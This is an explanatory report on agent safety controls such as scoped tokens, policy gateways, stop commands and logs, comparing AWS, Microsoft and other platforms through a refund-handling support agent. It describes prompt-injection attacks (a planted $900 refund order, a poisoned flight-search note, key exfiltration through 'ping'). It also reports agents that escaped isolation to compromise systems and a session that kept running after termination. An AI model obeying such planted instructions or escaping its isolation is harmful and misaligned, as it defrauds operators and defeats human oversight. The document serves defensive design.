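# Safety controls missing from AI agent frameworks, and why they are hard to add after deployment

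## What agent frameworks do and what production use requires

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. An agent framework, such as LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, is a library or platform for building such programs. It sends text to the model, reads the reply, runs whatever function the reply names, and repeats. A developer who already has a payment service and a mail server needs little code to connect both to a model through a framework.

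Before putting an agent in front of real customers, a company will want it to have its own narrow permissions, rules that apply to every action, a stop mechanism that works, some way to undo damage, and records of what happened. These controls are safety primitives, meaning that other safeguards depend on them. Frameworks are much better at connecting an agent's components than at providing these controls, so whoever builds the agent has to do much of that work.

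### One request through the loop

A customer-support agent at an online shop has four tools: it can read tickets, look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for their $80 back.

The harness, which is the program running around the model, fetches the ticket and assembles a block of text containing the company's instructions, a description of each tool and its arguments, and the customer's message. The model takes this text and produces more text, in this case a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here it names the order lookup and the order number from the ticket. The harness recognizes the format and runs the function, which logs in to the order database with a key that the developer stored for it. The function returns the order record, which shows one $80 lamp delivered on Tuesday. The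 harness appends the record to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a refund call for $80, the harness runs it, and the payment company moves the money. Another round produces an email to the customer. The model then produces a closing message with no tool call, which the harness treats as the end of the job.

The model produced text, and the harness turned some of it into effects, meaning changes outside the agent such as a payment or a sent email. The model itself never touched the database or the payment company. Any control over the agent has to either act between the text and the effect or repair the effect afterwards.

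The loop runs without any such control, which leaves several decisions to the developer, including which credentials the refund function uses and who may refuse a call. The easy choice of credentials is a single key to the shop's payment account. The agent then holds that key on every ticket, even when a customer only asks about opening hours, and the key works for any customer's order. Nobody can refuse a call in the bare loop, because the harness runs whatever it can parse.

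The developer also has to plan for stopping the agent partway through a task. If an operator kills the process between the refund and the email, the customer gets money and no explanation, and a refund request already on its way to the payment company still goes through. If the harness then restarts the ticket from the beginning, the customer may get $80 twice. The developer also has to know which effects the shop can reverse. The shop may be able to charge back a mistaken refund, which is a form of compensation (a new action that offsets an old one), but it can't remove the email from the customer's inbox.

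Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, grant that AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph are excellent at orchestration, which means arranging which model call or role comes next. But they argue that these frameworks enforce only "soft constraints", so nothing prevents an agent from skipping its reviewer and calling a destructive tool directly. Pan and Hou were presenting a rival design, and their claim is too sweeping, because a developer can write an ordinary check inside a tool's function in any framework. A fairer complaint is that the check depends on a developer remembering to write it.

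### An instruction in the prompt and a limit in the code

Suppose the shop wants a supervisor to approve any refund above $100. The developer can put that rule in the instructions at the top of the text, or add a check to the refund function that returns an error when the amount exceeds $100 and no approval is on file. The two look the same in a demonstration. But the instruction is only part of the model's input, and the model's output may not follow it, while the check runs every time the function is called, regardless of what the model produced.

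Pan and Hou give the example of an agent that is told to update training materials for Brand A but generates tool calls that change Brand B's. In their system, every tool call goes through a gateway, a separate service that checks the arguments, the permissions of the user who started the task, and the boundaries between brands and locations before the call runs. The gateway rejects the Brand B call regardless of why the model generated it.

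Pan and Hou report that on their own production platform 88.9% of tasks succeeded, with a 0.5% rate of errors in which risky operations ran without review. They also describe bypassing the gateway as architecturally impossible. Both can be true because the gateway requires human confirmation only when a formula scores an operation as medium or high risk, so a risky operation that scores too low presumably passes through the gateway without review.

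Sometimes the condition is wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several American universities and other companies, describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but let the network command `ping` run without it. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file that got the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and send them out in the address lookup that `ping` triggers. A developer can find the faulty line, correct it, and run the same command again to confirm that it now needs approval. An instruction in a prompt can't be checked this way, because the model following it today is weak evidence that it will follow it tomorrow when a ticket is worded differently.

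The Claude Code case is an example of prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads gets the agent to follow an outsider's instructions. The support agent is badly exposed to this because its job is to read messages from outsiders. A ticket might open with a complaint about a lamp and continue with a paragraph written to look like a notice from the shop's management, ordering a $900 refund. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of attack through a tool. An AI travel agent queries a compromised flight-search service, and a note field in the search results instructs it to authorize a $500 payment to the attacker.

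Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to an old problem, the mixing of code and data. Conventional computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers have long exploited this by getting a machine to run their data as a program. Databases had a version of the problem, and engineers found a good remedy in the prepared statement. The developer fixes the structure of a query before the user's input arrives, so the input cannot become a command. Language models have no equivalent because they receive instructions and data as a single stream of tokens.

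Developers mark off untrusted passages with delimiters and use filters that look for instructions hidden in data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have kept getting past both, and it makes the strong conjecture that they always will. The paper also grants that a more robust model leaves less for every other defense to stop. Its practical advice does not depend on the conjecture. It recommends building the system to stay secure even when the model's output is bad, treating the model as an operating system treats the programs it runs.

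Outsiders are only one source of bad output. The same paper mentions an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents under internal evaluation, with reduced safeguards, used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation, and they compromised systems at both companies. A check on the action works the same way whether the cause is an attacker, an error or a flaw in the model's objectives.

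### Older ideas about untrusted programs

Security engineers began treating programs as possible adversaries when people started to share computers. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to work on one machine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for a panel of experts that existing systems could not support this safely. The systems' designers had assumed a benign environment, so the controls caught accidents but did little against malicious users.

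The proposed remedy centers on the reference monitor, a component that uses a policy to permit or reject each program's request for a resource. Anderson required that the system always invoke the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test thoroughly.

These conditions rule out several designs for the support agent. If the refund rule takes effect only when the model chooses to call a "check policy" tool, the system does not always invoke it. If the rules sit in a file that the agent can edit with its own tools, they are not tamperproof. If the check is a second language model that reviews the main model's output, it may well catch mistakes, but nobody can verify it in Anderson's sense. Pan and Hou's design includes such a reviewer alongside the gateway.

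Anderson also warned that unless designers build security in from the start, a system has "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". His argument is that when developers add controls piecemeal, nobody can determine whether every part that needs a control has one. An agent is in one respect easier to retrofit than a 1972 operating system, because the harness already receives the model's requests in one format and at one point, where a check fits naturally. This advantage lasts only while structured tool calls are the agent's only way of affecting anything. An agent that can run shell commands has many other ways, including `ping`.

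Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, two of which matter most here. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, so the shop's agent cannot issue refunds while it answers a question about opening hours. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Zhang and colleagues stress that this covers each attempt, not just the first, so a second refund on the same ticket goes through the same check as the one before it.

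*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies these and related principles to eleven real attacks on agents. Its table marks a breach of least privilege in six and of complete mediation in three. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have. The cases were chosen to illustrate the principles, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each failure is in the field. They do suggest that permissions and checks on single actions miss some failures. For example, an agent allowed to read a customer's address and send email can still send the address to the wrong person.

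Agents also make the principles themselves harder to apply. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can pick the permissions it needs from a list and show them to the user at installation. The support agent's model chooses each action at run time, based on text that a stranger may have written. Different tickets need different permissions, so a fixed set that covers every ticket would allow refunds on all of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that an agent's permissions have to change with the task, which means that they must be derived from a request in ordinary language. The paper acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to verify that the derived policy matches what the user and the company intended.

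Complete mediation has a different problem. The monitor receives a well-formed refund call from the right program with a valid credential. The call is wrong because a planted paragraph led to it, but that paragraph is not in the call. The monitor therefore works best when it checks facts that the ticket's author cannot change by writing, such as whether the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket and whether the shop has already refunded it. A small program can look up both.

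### Five requirements and a test for each

A company's security staff will make the same demands of the support agent as of any software that moves money. Each demand comes with a test that a team can run on a test account without reading the framework's source code.

| Requirement | Test on the support agent |
|---|---|
| Scoped identity: the agent has an identity of its own, with permissions limited to its task and valid for a limited time | Use the agent's refund credential on an order unrelated to the current ticket. Does anything reject it? |
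| Policy enforcement: rules hold on every action | Delete the $100 rule from the prompt and tell the agent to refund $5,000. Does the refund still fail? |
| Stopping: a person can halt the agent | Order a stop while the agent works through a queue of refunds. Does the payment company receive any new request afterwards? |
| Rollback: the company can undo or offset an effect | Pick one of yesterday's refunds and suppose it was a mistake. Can the team name the action that offsets it, and what will stay uncorrected? |
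| Records: the company can reconstruct what happened | Give the logs to a colleague who was not there. Can the colleague trace a refund to its ticket, tool call, credential and approver without asking the model? |

The evidence in these tests should come from outside the model wherever possible, such as from the payment company's records, because an agent's statement that it has stopped is itself model output.

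A security test can prove that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. Anderson wrote that when a "tiger team", the hired attackers of the day, fails to break into a system, its security is still unknown. The reason, according to Saltzer and Schroeder, is that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it would require showing that its designers had anticipated every threat. Normal use will not expose the gaps either, because normal users do not look for improper ways in.

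The requirements can also conflict. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss an owner who revokes a user's access to a file while the user is working on it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive, but cutting off access immediately may cause serious disruption. An operator who needs to stop the support agent halfway through a refund faces the same choice, because the fastest way to stop it may leave the most to repair.

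### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act makes parts of this list legally binding for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires that these systems can automatically record events over their whole lifetime. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system can disregard, override or reverse its output, and can interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Killing an agent's process halfway through a refund would probably not meet that requirement. *Article 26* requires companies that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

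None of these duties applies yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law from July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

The shop's agent probably falls outside them even then. The law firm Arthur Cox, summarizing the Commission's draft guidelines, says a system cannot count as high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the uses listed there. Answering complaints about lamps is not a listed use. Screening job applicants is, so a similar agent used for that could count as high-risk.

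Under the amending regulation, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore leave an old high-risk agent unchanged and remain exempt from these duties, while a competitor that significantly redesigned its own agent, perhaps to add the missing controls, would have to meet them.

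## Checking which controls a platform already provides

A team building the support agent usually starts with a framework or rents a hosted platform that runs the agent on the vendor's servers, and either may already provide some of the five controls. A product page that lists "policy" and "observability" isn't enough to show that the agent has those controls, because a platform can include a feature that does nothing for a particular agent.

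For each requirement, the team should record which feature the vendor documents, whether it is generally available or still a preview that may change, whether it needs setup, and which of the agent's actions it covers. Product pages seldom describe setup or coverage, so the team has to read the technical documentation and then test any feature it plans to rely on.

### Rules that exist but do not apply

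Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the hosted agent platform of Amazon's cloud division AWS, has a policy engine that enforces rules only after the customer sets it up. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the engine stores the customer's rules and evaluates tool calls against them. The customer creates the engine, writes the rules and attaches the engine to a gateway, which then checks every tool call that passes through it. Even after this setup, the engine can't check a call that a shop's refund function makes directly to the payment company with a stored key, because the gateway never receives that call.

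When an engine is enforcing, it allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. The same page documents two settings that turn enforcement off, one on each rule and one on the connection between the engine and the gateway. When a rule is set to "log only", AgentCore records the result the rule would have produced but does not act on it. When the connection is set to "log only", no rule can block anything, including rules marked active.

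Log-only mode is a sensible way to try a new rule on live traffic, but it also makes it easy to leave a rule unenforced by accident. In AWS's sample listing of policies, a log-only content filter and an enforced refund limit both have the status "ACTIVE". A separate field shows each rule's mode, and the listing doesn't include the gateway's setting.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains Cedar, the language in which customers write these rules, and includes an example that makes a convenient test case. The example requires that only a user called John may process refunds, and only for "$500 or less", but its sample rule permits only amounts below 500 and so would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A team that requests refunds of $499, $500 and $501 on a test account will find the mismatch in minutes. It should then repeat the $501 request with the gateway set to log only, to see how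 an unenforced rule appears in the logs, and once more by a route that bypasses the gateway.

Ten refunds of $499 would all pass, because Cedar evaluates each request separately. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that AgentCore now supports Dogwood, a language for rules about sequences of actions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules require the gateway and all its targets to be in the same AWS account and Region. A shop that keeps its refund service in a separate account could write such a rule but would not be protected by it.

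The team also needs to know what each control does when it fails. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describe rate limits, added in August 2026, that an operator can set to zero to block a caller in an emergency. The change takes effect within 30 seconds. But the limits fail open, meaning that if the limiter has a temporary fault, it lets the affected request through. That is reasonable for managing traffic but poor for containing an agent that is sending out refunds, because the shop would want the limiter to refuse requests it can't check.

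### What a stop button stops

Microsoft Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building and hosting agents, and Agent 365 is a separate product for registering and overseeing agents across a company. Foundry has a Stop command, which according to Microsoft shuts down the agent's infrastructure and prevents new runs but "doesn't terminate existing runs". If a support agent is halfway through a queue of refunds when someone presses Stop, it may still issue the rest.

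An operator must delete an unpublished prompt-based agent to stop it. The operator can block incoming requests to an agent that runs outside Foundry, but the agent itself keeps running.

The Microsoft 365 admin center also has a Block command, but Microsoft warns in its guidance for administrators that this command only removes the agent from Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot. If an administrator used it during an incident, the agent would disappear from Teams but keep answering tickets that reach it by another route. According to the same guidance, stopping is unsupported for any agent without a published application, but according to Foundry's management page, unpublished hosted agents can be stopped. When a vendor's pages disagree like this, the team can only find out what its agent does by testing it.

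AgentCore's stop command works on one session at a time. According to AWS's *Stop a running session*, it terminates the session instantly. The operator must supply the session's identifier, but AWS's June 2026 list of API calls includes no command for listing running agent sessions. In July, AWS added a live count of active sessions, which helps operators notice a runaway session but doesn't identify it.

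One user's unconfirmed GitHub report, *Runaway Agent Issue*, describes an agent that kept calling the model after AgentCore had marked its session as terminated. The session ran for about 58 minutes and cost $72.67. The user ended it by revoking the role's permission to call the model, which would also have broken every other session using that role. One report isn't enough to tell how common this is, or whether AWS has since fixed it. But a team can test for it inexpensively by starting a harmless loop on a test account, requesting a stop, and checking whether new model calls keep appearing on the bill.

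### The platforms side by side

The table shows what AWS and Microsoft had documented up to November 2026. "Unknown" means the control may or may not exist, so the buyer should ask the vendor.

| Platform | Scoped identity | Policy enforcement | Stopping | Rollback | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Available: the agent can get access in its own name or on behalf of a user; the customer sets the permissions | Available after setup: the customer attaches a policy engine to a gateway | One named session at a time | No undo for outside effects in the release notes; the team must build it | Logs of policy decisions; the customer turns on gateway tracing |
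| Microsoft Foundry with Agent 365 | Each agent has its own identity, but prompt-based agents on a project's common endpoint share one | Available after setup: the customer configures checks on inputs, tool calls, tool responses and outputs | Stop prevents new runs and leaves current ones going; some agents allow only blocking or deletion | Unknown | Traces begin once the customer connects a monitoring service |
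| Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| LangGraph, OpenAI Agents SDK, Microsoft Agent Framework, CrewAI, Google's Agent Development Kit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Microsoft entries for identity and records both have limitations that are easy to miss. Agents that use a project's common endpoint share an identity, so the payment log can't distinguish their refunds. This is a good reason to follow Microsoft's advice not to use that endpoint in production. For records, Foundry collects traces only for runs that happen after the customer connects Application Insights, Microsoft's monitoring service, so a shop that connects it after a bad refund will have no trace of that refund. For policy, Microsoft lets customers place checks at four points in a run, including before a tool call and after the tool responds,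 but customers have to configure them.

A team can tell from an open-source framework's architecture some of the controls it can't provide. The framework can offer a hook that runs before each tool call, or a way to pause for approval, but it can't restrict a key that the payment company issued with full powers. Its hooks also can't catch an action that bypasses the library, such as a shell script that calls the payment company directly. Even if the framework's documentation is excellent, the team still has to arrange a restricted key and find out which actions bypass the hooks.

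A hosted platform can add controls around an agent built with any of these frameworks, though not always the full set. AgentCore's policy engine works on traffic at the gateway, so it applies however the developer built the agent. Foundry treats an agent on unsupported infrastructure as "custom". An operator can block a custom agent but not stop it, and detailed traces need extra work from the developer. A team that has chosen LangGraph, for example, should therefore check which controls it will have with the specific platform it plans to use.

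*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that Google announced its platform in April 2026 as a merger of two earlier products, Vertex AI and Agentspace, so 2025 reviews of either product may describe controls that have since moved or changed.

### Gaps that vendors closed in 2026

Any assessment of these platforms goes out of date quickly. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced the policy engine as a preview in December 2025. The engine became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), so a reviewer can no longer fairly say that AgentCore lacks production-ready policy enforcement. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced content checks at the gateway,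 including checks for prompt injection and exposure of sensitive data.

AWS later added features to address ways of bypassing the controls. Since June, customers have been able to configure an agent hosted on AgentCore to accept requests only from its gateway, so callers can't reach the agent directly. In September, AWS added hooks to its managed harness that can allow or deny each tool call before it runs. In November, it let companies limit access to AgentCore across all their accounts without changing each agent. Customers must configure each of these features, so an agent deployed in January doesn't get them automatically.

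Microsoft introduced Agent 365 in November 2025, with a registry of a company's agents and a way to quarantine unapproved ones (Microsoft, 2025). It became generally available on 1 May 2026, at $15 per user per month (Microsoft, 2026). The release covers agents that act on behalf of users and agents that work in the background with their own permissions. Support for agents that take part in team workflows was still in preview, and so was a feature that lists a company's agents on AWS and Google Cloud. Companies could not yet start or stop those AWS and Google Cloud agents from Agent 365, though Microsoft promised that ability "soon".

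### What vendors disclose

Few buyers can run all these tests before they sign a contract, so they depend heavily on what vendors publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much vendors publish about 30 prominent agent products. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, from the underlying model to emergency stops, using information that was public on 31 December 2025. They did not test how the products behaved. They gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

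Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Of the 13 most autonomous products, only four disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent, according to the index's *Further Details* page. The other nine may well run on models with published safety tests, but a test of the model alone doesn't cover the tools, permissions and stored memory a developer adds to it.

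The findings on specific controls are more useful to the support agent's team:

| Control | What the Index found among 30 products |
|---|---|
| Stopping | 20 documented a way to pause or stop. Four had no documented stop although they run autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n |
| Sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment that limits what it can reach) | Nine documented it, mostly coding tools and browser agents |
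| Monitoring | 10 provided detailed traces of actions. 12 had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit |

Staufer and colleagues found that customers on some enterprise platforms could only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. The shop would have to shut down the agent that answers delivery questions in order to stop the one that issues refunds. Seven of the 13 enterprise products described guardrails that a customer could set up but did not describe any sandboxing.

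These are counts of what companies had published, and a company may have a working stop control that it never described publicly. The Index uses "None found" where its researchers found no information and "None" where they confirmed that a feature was absent. Quoting the figures as "ten of 30 agents can't be stopped" loses that distinction. The Index also excludes development frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, and several of the products it covers have probably changed in the eleven months since the cutoff.

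Documentation can also describe controls that don't work. In early 2026, Dey and Viradecha tested Agentverse, a platform for hosting and connecting agents. Its documentation listed about 204 API endpoints, the addresses programs use to call the platform's functions. They found 29 fully operational with the standard credential, and another 15 that needed different authentication or extra parameters. Many calls in the newer version returned "not found" errors. Agentverse is one fast-changing platform, so the result doesn't carry over to AWS or Microsoft, but it does justify calling a vendor's stop command once before depending on it.

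### Who is responsible for each control

A buyer who finds a missing control may struggle to find anyone responsible for adding it. Staufer and colleagues describe a supply chain in which one company makes the model, another builds the agent platform, and a customer configures and deploys the result. Almost all the products they studied rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and most of the products' developers don't make those models.

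HubSpot Breeze, one of the case studies, is a platform on which businesses build agents from templates. HubSpot can't anticipate every way customers will use Breeze, and customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. Breeze agents need approval for their actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. Whether a person reviews an action therefore depends on both HubSpot's default and the customer's settings.

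Responsibility for the support agent is divided in the same way. The model's maker may have tested the model against prompt injection, and the platform runs the gateway, but the shop writes the refund rule, attaches the policy engine and holds the payment key. If a $900 refund goes out because someone left the gateway in log-only mode, the model and the platform both worked as documented. The shop's inventory should therefore record which company operates each control and which employee can change it.

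Even inside one company, the person who notices a problem may not be able to stop it. In Microsoft's system, an AI Administrator can't grant themselves the access needed to stop a Foundry agent and has to go through the agent's owner or a Global Administrator. Limiting privileges this way is sound practice, but a team should find out who those people are before an incident.

### What agent protocols define

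Every platform might in principle inherit some controls from the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Twenty of the Index's 30 products support it. In June, *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared MCP with four other protocols: A2A, for delegating tasks between agents; ACP, for structured messages; ANP, for routing; and ERC-8004, for agent identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain. Kang and Diponegoro read each specification and marked six capabilities as supported, partial or absent.

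None of the five protocols defined human escalation, which the paper describes as rules for when and how a decision goes to a person. Audit support was partial in MCP and ERC-8004 and absent in the other three. Developers can log the structured responses from MCP's tool calls, but the specification doesn't require a log that reveals tampering. No protocol scored more than two out of twelve points.

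The low totals matter less for most companies because four of the six criteria (membership, deliberation, voting and the preservation of dissent) concern groups of agents that reach decisions together. A shop with one support agent doesn't need these. It does need the other two, escalation and audit, but a platform or a developer can add them on top of a protocol, as AWS and Microsoft partly do with their logs.

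Kang and Diponegoro's strict definition of escalation also excludes MCP's elicitation mechanism, which looks close to what the shop wants. Elicitation lets a tool pause and ask for a person's input, and AWS's release notes illustrate it with a form that asks the user to confirm a refund. But AgentCore sends that question to the end user, who in a support chat may be the customer who asked for the money. The confirmation counts as approval only if the system verifies that the person answering is a supervisor with the authority to approve that refund.

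## Giving an agent its own identity and narrow permissions

To verify who approved a refund, the shop's systems must tell the supervisor, the customer and the agent apart. Many companies don't give their agents an identity that would make this possible. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed secret that a program sends with each request, and the service accepts requests from anyone who has the key.

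An identity lets the shop's systems recognize the agent (authentication), and the permissions attached to that identity determine what it may do (authorization). An agent with its own identity but unrestricted permissions can do as much damage as before, although the shop will know afterwards which agent did it.

### Three common starting points

The support agent's developer gave it one key to the shop's payment account because that took the least work. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US government's standards institute, lists the problems with such keys: they don't prove who is calling, they usually open the whole service, and people leave copies of them in configuration files and logs. If the shop's accounting script uses the same key, canceling it stops both programs.

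Another option is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Teams in a hurry often reuse an existing one. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing assistant whose developers gave it an old account with broad procurement rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that break company policy and supplier bank details that the agent changed during a data "fix". The account's permissions allowed all of these actions. A new service account for the agent alone would help with the investigation and let the company shut off that one agent. But the account would still have the same permissions on every task, and logs under its name wouldn't show which employee had started the work.

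Some teams give the agent an employee's login. The agent then has all of that employee's rights, and other systems record its actions as the employee's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, calls this impersonation. The problem is worst when the agent works through a browser, because it clicks the same buttons in the same session as the employee and bypasses any check on structured calls, such as API requests.

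| Starting point | Can the shop tell agent from user? | Can it narrow one task? | Can it revoke one agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | No, the log shows only the key | No | No, every program with the key stops |
| Existing service account | It can tell software from people, but not the agent from other software | No | No, other software on the account stops too |
| New service account for the agent | Yes, but the log doesn't show who started the task | Not with fixed permissions | Yes |
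| Employee's login | No | No | Only by cutting off the employee as well |

### Exchanging one token for a narrower one

OAuth is the standard that lets people authorize a program to use another service for them without giving it their password. The program receives a token, a signed credential that usually expires. An ordinary token names one party, so it can identify the employee or the agent but can't show that the agent is acting for the employee. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, allows a token to name both.

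*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes using it on a production gateway in front of dozens of tool servers. The paper's steps apply to the support agent with small changes. Suppose Dana, a support employee, opens the ticket about the broken lamp and assigns it to the agent.

1. Dana logs in through the shop's single sign-on system, which issues a token that names her. Its audience, meaning the program it is intended for, is the agent.
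2. The agent's harness sends this token back to the sign-on system, proves its own identity, and asks for a token that will work at the refund gateway for this ticket.
3. The sign-on system checks the first token and checks that this agent may act for Dana.
4. It issues a second token that names both Dana and the agent, with the gateway as its audience.
5. The harness attaches the second token to the refund call. The gateway verifies the signature, audience and expiry, compares the call with the permissions in the token, and logs both names.

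The contents of the second token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "refund-gateway",
  "iat": 1796482800,
  "exp": 1796483400,
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "refund", "order": "4417", "max_usd": 80 }
  ]
}
```

"Sub", short for subject, identifies the user whose authority the agent is using. "Act", short for actor, identifies the agent. The two times are 600 seconds apart, so the token works for ten minutes. The last field uses Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for permissions more specific than "may issue refunds". The order database and the mail server would each get their own token.

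Kumar and colleagues say the most common configuration mistake comes in step 3. The sign-on system has to expect the agent as the audience of the first token, but teams often enter the gateway instead, so valid exchanges fail. A developer under pressure might fix this by switching off the audience check, which would let the agent exchange a token that Dana had given to a different application.

The harness should keep both tokens out of the text it sends to the model, since a planted instruction can't make the model reveal a secret it never received. A thief who copies a token from elsewhere can still use it until it expires. NIST recommends an extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which makes the token useless without a cryptographic key that only the harness holds.

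In step 2, the harness can prove its identity with a certificate under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software. The infrastructure issues the certificate automatically and renews it often, so the harness doesn't need a stored password, which would bring back the long-lived secret. The certificate proves that the right program is running, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee what the program will do next.

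Some tickets arrive overnight, when no employee is there to assign them. Kumar and colleagues treat unattended work as a separate case in which the agent uses its own service account and can never obtain a token that names a person. If the shop filled in the support manager's name to give every token the same format, the log would wrongly show that the manager had authorized the refunds.

### Working out the effective permission

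Three limits apply to the lamp ticket: what Dana may do, the most the shop ever lets this agent do, and what this ticket calls for. The agent should have only what all three allow:

effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task's grant

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets. For a limit on an amount, the overlap is the smallest figure.

| | Dana's rights | Agent's ceiling | Task's grant | Effective permission |
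|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Any | Any | Order 4417 | Order 4417 |
| Refund | Up to $500 | Up to $100 | Up to $80 | Up to $80 |
| Email | Any address | Customers only | This customer | This customer |
| Change prices | Yes | No | No | No |

If a paragraph planted in the ticket gets the model to request a $900 refund, the gateway refuses the request. If a trainee with no refund rights assigns the same ticket, the first column rules out any refund, even though the agent could issue one for Dana. This stops employees from using the agent to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves.

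Token exchange provides a place to put the result of this calculation, but the shop has to configure something to produce it. In Kumar and colleagues' design, the gateway decides whether a person may use a tool at all, with the rule that an agent "inherits, never exceeds" the user's role, and the system behind the tool decides which records the person may access. That works well for a mail system that has a record of every employee. The payment company has no record of Dana, so the shop's gateway or refund function must check the order and the amount itself.

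The task's grant is the weakest of the three limits because it has to be derived for each ticket. For refunds, ordinary code can look up the order attached to the ticket and use its price as the limit. Deriving the grant is harder for a request such as "sort out whatever went wrong with my last few deliveries". South suggests letting a model translate such requests into a formal policy, which the system then enforces. The translation could still be wrong, so the agent's fixed ceiling matters most on the vaguest tickets.

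Permissions are even harder to set when people share an agent. Suppose Dana and the trainee both give the agent instructions in one chat channel. If the agent uses only the rights they have in common, it can't issue refunds while the trainee is in the channel. If it uses the rights of whoever spoke last, it may show the trainee records that it retrieved for Dana. South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents.

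Even on a simple ticket, the agent could refund the full $80 for a lamp that arrived intact. Permissions can limit the loss to one order, but they don't help the agent judge whether the customer is telling the truth.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

A larger shop might split the work, with a coordinating agent that assigns refunds to one sub-agent and emails to another. Each should receive a part of the coordinator's permissions and nothing else:

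Dana's permissions ⊇ coordinator's permissions ⊇ refund agent's permissions

The symbol ⊇ means that the set on the left contains everything in the set on the right. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) turns this rule into a procedure. At each handover, software outside the model gives the child agent only the permissions that the parent holds and the child's role allows. The child can't receive a permission its parent lacks, so permissions never grow along the chain. Prohibitions accumulate, so a child can't drop a restriction that its parent was under. An attacker who takes over the email agent can send this customer a bad email but can't issue a refund.

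Keeping each agent's permissions within its parent's doesn't limit what the agents spend in total. If the coordinator may refund up to $80 and passes that limit to two refund agents, each can refund $80 within its permissions, and the customer receives $160. Muruaga therefore adds a budget that the infrastructure tracks along the chain, with the parent's earlier spending counted against each child's budget. The proof that the possible damage never increases depends on this running total. The proof covers only a single chain, so a shop that runs two refund agents side by side needs one shared total for the whole ticket.

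OAuth tokens can record such a chain by nesting one actor inside another. After the coordinator hands work to the refund agent, the token might contain this:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
  },
  "scope": "refunds:all"
}
```

This token accurately records that Dana's authority went through the coordinator to the refund agent, but it also lets the refund agent refund every order in the shop. The sign-on system added a name at the handover but did not narrow the scope, and nesting the names does not require it to. Muruaga notes that, in general, nested actors record a delegation without reducing it. An auditor who sees a complete chain of names still has to compare the permissions at each step.

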